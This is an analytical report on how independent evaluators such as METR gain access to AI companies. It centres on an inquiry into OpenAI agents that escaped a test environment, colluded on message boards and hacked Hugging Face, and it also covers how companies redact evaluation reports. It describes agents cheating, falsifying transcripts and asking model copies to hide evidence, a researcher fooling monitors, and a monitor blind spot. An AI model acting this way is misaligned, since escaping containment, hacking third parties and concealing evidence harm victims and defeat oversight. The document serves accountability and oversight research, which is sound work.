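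Evaluators depend least on what a company thinks to mention when they can inspect its records themselves. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their raw chains of thought. The investigators could see how the agents had divided up the work and why some joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. A written summary from the company might well have left out this kind of detail.

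The investigators still needed people to explain the records. They thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They had returned a second time partly to clarify how the datasets had been put together, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts. The data still did not capture a small fraction of the relevant activity. The investigators also found that, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the text, though always on a small scale. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

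Testing a safeguard directly can reveal weaknesses that a description of it does not, because testers can look for kinds of misbehaviour that the company didn't think of when it measured the safeguard's accuracy. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic for evidence that its monitors were accurate, and Anthropic provided some. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving AI and, METR reports, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Anthropic could have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought that current models would find this very hard. The two exercises were months apart and may have covered different systems, so the second doesn't show that the 2025 evidence was wrong.

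Direct access will matter more if models learn to hide misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed it, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents. If a later model showed far fewer of these signs, it might be better behaved, or it might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR says an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't determine which, because that takes deep access to the company's internal systems. The Decoder reports that, when investigating incidents, METR also wants to run automated searches over training data to find out how often a model did something similar in training, a question staff could hardly answer from memory.

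### METR's list of what companies should share

Evaluators would have to explain fewer individual requests if companies knew the questions in advance. On 27 June 2025, as its evaluation of GPT-5 approached, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which it describes as a list of areas for transparency about risk, with specific technical questions that a developer could answer. METR presented the list as its views at the time, so it is not an agreed standard, and no company has to follow it. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) names information requested from companies as one of the main kinds of evidence for its planned risk assessments, along with real-world impacts, capability tests and extrapolation from past trends.

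The requests that METR made over the following year fall into five areas:

- **Capabilities:** whether METR's results match the company's own evidence, how much computing power went into the model, and whether the company knows of tools or techniques that make the model perform much better.
- **Training:** whether the company suppressed any relevant ability, and whether training could have taught the model to hide its reasoning or to underperform in tests.
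- **Architecture:** how much thinking the model can do without writing it down.
- **Internal use:** what the company's AI agents do, which systems they can reach, and how much human oversight they have.
- **Monitoring and incidents:** how the company watches its agents, how accurate its monitors are, and what misbehaviour it has found.

A company that knows these subjects are coming can find the right staff early and have its lawyers raise any objections before the evaluator starts work. It can also keep the records the evaluator will need. Without records of incidents, for example, an evaluator can't tell whether none happened or nobody wrote them down. Anthropic's sabotage report relied partly on the company not having seen certain kinds of worrying incident, and METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

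## Limits on scope, time and models: the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test environment broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had tried to isolate the environment from the internet. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says that a model it used only for internal research was mainly responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried it out (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved.

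### What METR wanted from an investigation

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents of this kind. The Decoder reports that METR wanted companies to keep systematic records of them and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious ones. In May, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

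Under the proposal, investigators would first establish which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then examine the cause and the company's planned fixes.

Complete transcripts can show what an agent did and how it reasoned, but not how often the same model would do it again or what in its training made it likely. To learn that, investigators need to run the models and search the training data, which METR also asked for. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the resulting model behaves differently.

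METR accepted that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. It carried out this kind of inquiry at OpenAI and put the word "brief" in the title of its report.

### The questions OpenAI allowed

The agreement of 29 July limited the investigators to seven questions about the attack on Hugging Face:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
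2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the hacking test contribute to the misbehaviour?

METR writes that the first six questions closely resemble ones in its own proposal and that OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh comes closest to asking about causes, but it concerns the test rather than OpenAI's training. The test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The answer to the seventh question was still useful, because METR found that agents with an impossible task searched widely for ways to cheat. The models could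 instead have reported that the task was impossible, and the investigators would have had to look at training to learn why they didn't.

OpenAI and the investigators left out that subject and two others from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have been willing to do something more harmful. They also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI drew on METR's work in writing its report, but METR did not see the report before publication and could not confirm its claims.

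OpenAI limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to a shared internal system on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. METR could support the end date from the transcripts and Hugging Face's own account, but checking the start date was outside its scope. Nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. METR asked for and received one from 26 June, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps between then and early July.

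OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's redaction summary statement says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Without the right to describe the terms, METR could have published the same findings, but readers might have assumed it had been free to look wherever it wanted.

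### Six days in three visits

OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. They arrived on the evening of 29 July and began with about 80 transcripts and some of the agents' messages. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and all the messages from the agents' main message board, but the messages came late on the final day. In the draft they sent OpenAI on 1 August, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data were.

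Their worry was justified because OpenAI had collected these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. This method probably overrepresents agents that joined the attack, so the transcripts can't show what proportion took part. It also tends to miss activity that OpenAI didn't know to search for.

On 3 August, METR proposed collecting a broader set of data, but offered to continue with what it had if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that reconstructing the full data would take substantially longer. It invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August to ask questions and continue their analysis.

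During that visit, the investigators measured how much of the agents' activity was missing from their collection of transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts they came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI later found six of the fifteen in a more detailed search. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and estimated that the collection contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

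OpenAI invited the investigators again and gave them about 1,200 transcripts on 15 and 16 August, some of which they already had. This time it selected transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anything. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93. METR concluded that its final collection of about 1,300 transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message board activity, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

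The third visit made the report much better. Most of the published analysis, including all the graphs, draws on data from that visit. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, METR would have had to publish with data on less than a third of the relevant activity or not publish at all.

The investigators could tell that the transcripts left out most of the attack only because they had a nearly complete set of messages to compare them with. With the transcripts alone, they would have known only that the collection was selective. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request every dataset.

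### What the missing access ruled out

By the end, OpenAI had largely met METR's requests for transcripts and interviews, within the dates OpenAI had chosen, but not the requests that would have let the investigators test explanations.

| What METR called for | What the investigators had | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Running every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main model | How often the main model would behave this way, or whether it would do worse |
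| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from 7 to 13 July | What agents did in training from May, or inside OpenAI after 13 July |
| Staff interviews | Conversations with nine researchers | Whether what staff said about training was correct |
| Searches of training data | No such searches, since training was out of scope | How often similar behaviour occurred in training |
| Ablation tests | None | Which part of training produced the behaviour |
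| An assessment of planned fixes | None, since fixes were out of scope | Whether the fixes would prevent another incident |

**The investigation's dates** covered the attack on Hugging Face but not what came before and after. OpenAI said at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. Several OpenAI researchers also told the investigators about the earlier message boards. METR could mention these boards in a footnote, but it could not say how common their use had been or whether OpenAI should have stopped it sooner.

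The end date also weakened the evidence from within the period. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents materially altered the messages, but it had no transcripts from those last days and couldn't rule it out. METR also couldn't ask whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, although The Decoder reports that OpenAI had acknowledged compromised credentials on four other platforms.

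The main model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. With access to the main model, the investigators could have tested METR's explanation that impossible tasks drove the agents to look for cheats, by comparing how often the model cheated on solvable and impossible tasks. They could also have tried clearer instructions, or offered the model a chance to do something more harmful. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but its behaviour would have been weak evidence about the main model, which OpenAI described as "highly-persistent".

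OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident. Locking away a model that has just escaped from a test environment makes sense, and OpenAI would have needed a far better environment before running it again. That justifies delay and strict conditions, but a permanent ban would prevent anyone from testing an explanation of the incident on the model that mostly caused it. OpenAI's own account presumably lacks such tests too, unless the company ran them before it locked the model away.

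The investigation probably lost the most by not being able to examine how the agents were trained. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they treated requests on the message board as instructions. METR was not allowed to pursue this. According to Forlini, OpenAI's report acknowledged that it trains agents to communicate and that unintended communication "rose sharply over the course of training". OpenAI therefore had evidence about a plausible cause, but no outsider could check how strong the connection was.

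METR also couldn't investigate whether the research model might influence OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by producing training data for other models. If it did, isolating the model might not contain the problem. OpenAI redacted some information about how it had trained and used the model, citing intellectual property.

OpenAI says that it has since improved its monitoring and made its test environments harder to escape. Those changes affect whether a similar incident could happen again, but METR's report can't support or contradict OpenAI's claim. The involvement of outside investigators doesn't mean that they approved the changes.

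### Using a participant to analyse the evidence

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The investigators used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, often with one agent directing many others. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free. Over the three visits, OpenAI also raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The model's usual hacking filters obstructed the analysis at first, and OpenAI then gave the investigators a version without them.

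METR says that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. But the investigators were relying on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to describe the conduct of other copies of itself and of a model it had worked with.

The analysis agents made ordinary mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, so the investigators could check only part of it.

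METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, and it replied that the first may have exaggerated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the action. METR saw no outright lie in either account, but it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled it elsewhere, since the model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted.

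This affects some findings more than others. A person can open a message, find the transcript of the agent that wrote it and see whether the two match. OpenAI repeated one of these checks on a larger sample and supplied the exact times of 20 actions, which broadly confirmed the investigators' estimated timeline. The counts of agents that used the message board and of agents that joined the attack depend on automated searches, so they may be somewhat wrong, but a modest error wouldn't change the conclusion that this was a large collective effort.

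Claims that something rarely or never happened are weaker. If a reviewer tends to excuse bad behaviour, its mistakes will mostly make the agents look better than they were. METR found few signs that agents meant to deceive people rather than the automated scoring system, but says its searches may have missed much clearer examples.

METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. The investigators ran twelve automated searches over the final transcripts but did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them. Repeating the most important searches with another developer's model would have reduced the conflict of interest. OpenAI would probably have objected to sending raw chains of thought to a competitor, but the investigators might have been able to run an openly available model on OpenAI's machines.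 That model might have been less capable, but it would have had no part in the incident.

### The dispute over independence

On 3 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the inquiry. According to a letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), the newspaper said the company had allowed data on only one week and limited other access. The formal period was longer, but the description is fair because the investigators had so little data from before 7 July. Fortune (2026) also pointed out that they had only a few days on site and couldn't examine the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

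The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing information to the public. According to an essay published by the Dwarkesh podcast, agents at OpenAI secretly cooperated in three successive episodes over three months, and METR and Redwood covered only the second.

Some online commenters thought the investigators should have refused to continue. One argued that the agents had begun to cooperate before the period for which the investigators had proper records, so the investigators should have asked for the earlier records and publicly withdrawn if OpenAI refused. OpenAI had already announced that it was working with METR, so a withdrawal would have embarrassed it. On this view, by staying, the investigators let OpenAI take credit for outside scrutiny while it controlled what they could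 examine. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes their work as "a third-party assessment of the model behavior observed during the incident", which doesn't show how much the agreement had excluded.

METR itself supplied some of the best evidence for the critics. It took no payment beyond free model access, but it acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. It says these considerations influenced its judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. After feedback from OpenAI, it made corrections and also changed the report's emphasis and tone. METR stands by its substantive conclusions. Independence depends on more than whether OpenAI paid for the work or altered a finding. Readers have more reason to doubt the report's tone, including its praise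 for the exercise as "an excellent precedent", than its account of what the agents did.

The replies to the critics are also substantial. OpenAI let the investigators return twice, the second time after learning that its earlier transcripts left out most of the attack. METR makes the limits easy to find by giving the dates in scope at the top of the web version and listing the excluded subjects in the text.

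The report also included information that OpenAI had not made public. Forlini credits METR and Redwood with new details about the message board, including that about 1,200 agents had used it and 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report contained none of the agents' messages, whereas METR published many of them, along with extracts from the agents' reasoning. Critics of OpenAI have since used these findings. Common Dreams reports that two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI cited them in The Guardian.

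If the investigators had withdrawn after the first visit, the public would probably have lost most of this. Withdrawing would have been better if OpenAI had forbidden them to describe the limits, because readers would then have mistaken a narrow inquiry for a full one. Critics are right that an evaluator who never withdraws has little to bargain with. But METR obtained wider terms from Anthropic soon afterwards, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so accepting OpenAI's terms did not commit it to the same limits elsewhere. Some critics want the law to compel companies to admit investigators after a serious incident, rather than leaving the terms to negotiation.

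One of the excluded questions soon became important. In early September, researchers reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had taken over an abandoned German website and used it to communicate for weeks, leaving nearly 20,000 posts. Reuters reported, in a passage quoted by Willison, that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier and kept it quiet, and that some of the company's own investigators had wanted to examine the broader pattern more closely. METR had proposed on 28 July that investigators ask about that pattern, but the agreement it reached the next day left the question out.

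## Legal and communications review, and redaction of the report

On Friday 14 November 2025, METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had tested the model under an NDA, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the report as published on Wednesday 19 November, so OpenAI's reviewers had Monday, Tuesday and any time they worked over the weekend. METR was also short of time, because OpenAI had warned it only two days before it sent the draft that a bug might have affected the model and that it should ideally rerun its tests.

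On such a schedule, neither side has time to argue over many sentences. An evaluator that wants to publish while people are still forming opinions of a new model has to settle disputes quickly or drop the disputed material.

### From draft to publication

An AI company may have its engineers check a draft for factual mistakes and its lawyers check it for trade secrets, broken promises to third parties and sentences that someone could quote in a lawsuit. Its communications staff may consider how journalists and customers will react, and whether the report will come out on the day of a product launch. The company then tells the evaluator what it wants changed. The evaluator can agree, suggest vaguer wording or, if its contract allows, refuse.

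METR's report on the Hugging Face attack describes its negotiations with OpenAI in some detail. METR had first given OpenAI a private report with more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI cited intellectual property and let METR publish only thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others. It put the paraphrases in curly brackets and added angle brackets where it wasn't sure what the agent had meant. One agent appears as "PHASEONE[big]" because OpenAI redacted the second half of its name. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on how to describe each redaction.

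A paraphrase keeps the gist of an agent's reasoning, but a reader who suspects that METR misunderstood the agent can't check the original words. That matters in an inquiry into whether agents knew they were doing something wrong, because the answer can depend on whether an agent wrote "cheat" or "find another route". The brackets at least show readers which passages to treat with more caution.

### Four powers over a draft

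A company that "reviews" a report may have any of four powers, which differ mainly in who has the last word.

| Power | What the company may do | Who has the last word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Read the text early and prepare a response | The evaluator | METR's 2026 report on four companies, which saw a draft a week ahead |
| Correction of errors | Point out mistakes and ask for changes | The evaluator | Minor edits for accuracy to the same report |
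| Removal of confidential facts | Strike out non-public information | The company on those facts, the evaluator on everything else | METR's report on the Hugging Face attack |
| Approval of the whole text | Refuse permission to publish | The company | METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol |

The power to remove information from a report and the power to approve the report have much the same effect when a company wants only small cuts, but they differ when the evaluator reaches an unwelcome conclusion. Suppose an evaluator reads a secret log of incidents and decides that a model is too dangerous to use. A company that can only remove information can delete the incidents but not stop the evaluator from publishing its opinion of the model, while a company that must approve the report can block both. METR wrote in its note on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI would have had the legal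 right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

Confidential facts can't always be separated from conclusions, because a conclusion can itself be confidential. For example, an evaluator that concludes that a company's unreleased model is far ahead of every rival can hardly publish that without revealing something the company has kept secret. A contract that only lets the company remove material should therefore state which kinds of conclusion the evaluator may always publish, such as its overall judgement of the risk.

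METR didn't need OpenAI's approval to publish parts of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation that depended only on access that had since become public. In practice, this exception protects tests that anyone can repeat once a model is on sale, but not findings based on raw chains of thought, internal incidents or the company's answers to questions, which outsiders can't reproduce.

METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would look for confidential information and would not judge conclusions about risk. It says that it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. But a company can abandon an informal understanding at any time, and would be most tempted to do so when a report threatened an important launch. The communications team also had to approve the text, which is odd because its members specialise in how things sound, not in recognising trade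 secrets as a lawyer or an engineer could. They may have been checking what OpenAI had already announced, which would be a legitimate reason to involve them, but METR doesn't explain their role.

METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It defended the arrangement as a way to try out the mechanics of outside evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. It also thought it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks. An evaluator may well not recognise a secret, because it doesn't know what each of the developer's rivals has already worked out. This is a good reason to let a company remove confidential facts, but a much weaker reason to let it approve the rest of the text.

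A company could read the whole report while having power over only the confidential parts. This would address the concern that its secrets can be spread through the text so that no single sentence reveals them. Even if someone has to make the final decision before a deadline, it doesn't have to be the company.

### How approval shapes a draft before anyone objects

An evaluator who needs a company's approval to publish knows roughly which sentences the company will dislike. Any of them could delay the whole report, including findings that nobody disputes, so the evaluator has a reason to soften or remove them before sending the draft. Because the company hasn't requested these changes, the evaluator has no cuts to mark or disclose, and the company may never learn that the changes were made.

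METR's assurance about tone and conclusions covers only the changes it made after OpenAI's review. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but it would also be true if METR had chosen its words with the reviewers in mind from the start. Even METR's staff might find it hard to say how much they had done this, because writers rarely record the sentences they decide not to write.

There is some evidence that evaluators hold back unflattering claims. In its 2026 report on four companies, METR sometimes left out such claims when it could not solidly defend them and they had little bearing on its main assessment. Careful writers drop weak claims anyway, but it would be a problem if METR required stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones. METR's wish to keep good relations with the companies affected the text even though they had no right to approve it. An approval right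 presumably adds to the pressure, though nobody has measured by how much.

A company's formal power over a report can even be a poor guide to how much the text changes. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR reported no change of tone in either. OpenAI could only remove non-public information from the Hugging Face report, but METR changed the tone of that report after OpenAI's feedback. One likely reason is that the Hugging Face report dealt with a crisis at OpenAI, while the other two mostly dealt with test results, and companies have more to say about the tone of a report that could embarrass them.

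### What OpenAI cut and what it left in

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. When someone asked about redactions on LessWrong, Sato listed three kinds of material that METR had removed:

- further details and the specific language of the assurance checklist;
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August.

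Sato repeated METR's statement, from the report's note on independence, that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions or tone. He thought this kind of review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

The risk of distillation is a fairly good reason to keep long reasoning extracts private. The reason for withholding the checklist's wording is less clear. Less than three months later, METR published in full the similar checklist it had given Anthropic, so questions of this kind were evidently not too sensitive to publish, though OpenAI's version may have contained something specific to GPT-5.

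The missing context about the interim report might have interested the public most. METR was testing GPT-5 before its release, and an account of what it told OpenAI on 1 August could have helped readers judge how OpenAI used METR's work, including whether the company had time to act on the findings. METR could honestly say that the cut did not affect its conclusions about the model, since those conclusions concerned what GPT-5 could do.

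**The gpt-oss review** of October 2025 combined limits on scope with a requirement for approval. OpenAI planned to let anyone download gpt-oss, so it first tried malicious fine-tuning, deliberately training the model to be dangerous in biology and hacking to find out what a hostile user might achieve. METR reviewed the method under an NDA that required it to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that would help draw out dangerous abilities or add tests, that bore on catastrophic risk, and that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had also invited proposals for safeguards. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

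METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight, plus one urgent recommendation that it considered partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. Some of the advice clearly mattered. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten experts on all but one of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, so a great deal depended on its accuracy. METR recommended extra checks, and OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version after finding that the earlier one had overestimated their performance.

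OpenAI only partly addressed one of METR's recommendations, which was to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as highly capable of causing harm. OpenAI first described its decision as a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR published this criticism with OpenAI's approval, but at OpenAI's request it removed some of the supporting detail, a comparison with an earlier draft. This was the only material edit that OpenAI requested.

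This case is mildly encouraging, since a company that wanted only praise would have cut more. But OpenAI had already kept the most awkward subject out of the report when it set the scope, by not asking METR whether to release gpt-oss.

**A withheld fact in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report** shows how much a reader can sometimes work out. METR wanted to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's models might manage within six months. OpenAI might have had similar models internally for a while before release, so METR started its projection 60 days earlier. This gave a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR adopted 20 hours as a cautious upper limit. After METR had chosen the 60 days, OpenAI gave it its first information on the subject. This let METR judge the matter more confidently, and it still believed the 20-hour limit was justified. The published table of OpenAI's assurances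 describes what OpenAI shared only as "confidential information related to our assumptions".

By a rough calculation, if task length doubles every four months, it takes about ten weeks to grow from 13.4 to 20 hours. OpenAI's real head start was probably no more than about ten weeks longer than the 60 days METR assumed, or METR would have had to raise its limit. Faster growth would make that margin smaller. But the head start could just as easily have been much shorter than 60 days, and METR's wording doesn't indicate which is true. A reader who thinks METR's method is wrong can't apply a better method to the real figure.

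**The GPT-5.6 Sol report** of June 2026 went through the same kind of approval and still contained unflattering material. METR reported that the model cheated frequently and that, in incidents inside OpenAI, it had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Outsiders could have discovered the cheating after release but would not have known about the incidents. OpenAI could probably have kept the incidents out of the report but chose not to.

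In May 2026, METR published its report on four companies, including OpenAI, under agreements that gave none of them the right to approve it. METR called this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements. A month later, however, OpenAI's communications and legal staff again had to approve a METR report. OpenAI had allowed METR more editorial independence in a report that also covered its rivals than in an evaluation of its own new model.

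### Anthropic's redactions in 2025

For its sabotage report, Anthropic redacted its own text and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. METR received the full report, the version Anthropic planned to publish and the proposed replacement text. Anthropic wanted it to consider four things:

- how extensive the redactions were;
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
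- whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. METR found that the redactions were relatively small and fitted those reasons. They covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR confirmed that Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could be fairly sure that the other passages were complete. METR judged that disclosing any of the redacted information would have done little for transparency or safety, and might have done harm.

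Two of Anthropic's redactions mattered to METR's assessment. One removed an estimate of how much effective computing power had grown since Claude Sonnet 3.7. Effective computing power is the amount of computation the same performance would have required with the algorithms held fixed, so it counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. The estimate was part of Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 was similar enough to earlier models to make a sudden leap in dangerous abilities unlikely. The other redaction removed details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which METR needed to agree that the report's conclusions applied to both models.

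METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the information but asked it to summarise what it had cut. Anthropic then told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in computing power and added some details about Opus 4.1. This is better than an unexplained redaction because readers know what kind of evidence exists, why it matters and who has seen it. But they still can't tell whether computing power grew by a factor of two or ten, so they can't judge for themselves whether the two models are similar enough.

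Redaction marks show where a company removed text from a report, but not what it left out from the start. Anthropic also gave METR documents on why Opus 4 fell below one of its capability thresholds, but never included them in the report. If Anthropic hadn't mentioned this in a sentence, readers couldn't have learned from the redactions that the documents existed.

Anthropic could also review METR's text for leaks before publication. METR was not allowed to reproduce Anthropic's answers to the assurance checklist, but it told readers that Anthropic's first answer on training pressure had turned out to be wrong, and that Anthropic had reported some pressure to hide misaligned reasoning in its non-public answers. Anthropic let both statements stand, which is to its credit. But this was not a hard test, because METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was very low. It would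 be more informative to see how a company treated a review that found its model dangerous.

Anthropic used almost the same policy in February 2026 for its report on Opus 4.6. It again promised to let reviewers comment on whether the redactions were appropriate, but its reasons for redacting now included "commercially sensitive or proprietary information". Adding "proprietary" could widen the category, since nearly everything a company knows about its own models is proprietary, although Anthropic still had to weigh each redaction against the public benefit. In another risk report that month, Anthropic removed a whole appendix and its title, leaving only "[Appendix redacted]" in the table of contents, so readers can't tell whether the appendix concerns their question.

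### Other evaluators

All these cases involve METR, but readers of a report by UK AISI, CAISI or Apollo Research also need to know who at the company read the draft, what they could change, and whether the evaluator is free to describe the terms of the review. A government body such as UK AISI or CAISI can refuse to let a company approve its conclusions, but it may accept some limits if it needs the company's voluntary cooperation.

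Anthropic gave METR permission to talk to Apollo about Opus 4, which suggests that the two evaluators could not otherwise have discussed the model. Such a restriction would limit what evaluators can learn from each other, but it wouldn't show whether Anthropic could edit Apollo's published findings.

### One sentence in six versions

Suppose an evaluator writes in a draft, "In March, the company's monitor missed 14 of 50 attempts by an unreleased model to copy its own weights, because it reads only the last page of each transcript." The company then asks for a series of cuts, each of which leaves the sentence true.

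| What the public reads | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
| The full sentence | The monitor has a serious weakness with a simple cause, and the company can probably fix it |
| "In March, the company's monitor missed 14 of 50 attempts by an unreleased model to copy its own weights." | The monitor probably misses between 17 and 42% of such attempts, for an unknown reason |
| "The company's monitor missed some attempts by an unreleased model to copy its own weights." | The monitor is imperfect against a serious danger, but it may have missed one attempt or nearly all of them |
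| "The company's monitor missed some unwanted actions." | Almost nothing, since the same is true of any monitor |
| "[Redacted for security reasons]" | The evaluator wrote something about security, which may have been good or bad news |
| Nothing, with no mark | Nothing, and a reader may wrongly assume that the evaluator found no problem |

(The range in the second row is a 95% confidence interval, and it assumes that the 50 attempts were typical.)

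The company has a good security reason for the first cut, because an attacker who knew that the monitor reads only the last page could hide everything earlier in the transcript. Once that detail is gone, the figures give an attacker little practical help, so the company would need a different reason to remove them. This cut also harms the public most, because readers need to know that the monitor missed 14 of 50 attempts, not just "some", to argue that the company shouldn't rely on it.

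The vague sentence about unwanted actions may serve readers worse than the open redaction because it looks like a complete finding. Readers who see a redaction know to ask what is missing. A company that cares about appearances would probably prefer the vague sentence.

An evaluator that has to remove figures from its report can still convey much of their meaning by stating its own judgement, such as "The monitor failed so often that we gave it no weight in our assessment." Readers then have to trust the evaluator's idea of "so often", but they know what the evidence suggested and how much it mattered. If the contract allows the company to remove this sentence too, the company in effect has power over the conclusion.

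### The redaction summary statement

At the top of its May 2026 report on four companies and of its Hugging Face report, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted it. METR would have to qualify this statement only if a company had removed a fact that METR considered important to its conclusions and the text didn't note the removal. In the Hugging Face report, METR explained that the statement tells readers whether OpenAI had redacted important information that the two sides could not agree how to describe. The statement can therefore remain unqualified after heavy cuts, as long as the two sides agree how to describe the important ones. OpenAI kept more than seventy raw reasoning extracts out of that report, and METR still made the statement without qualification.

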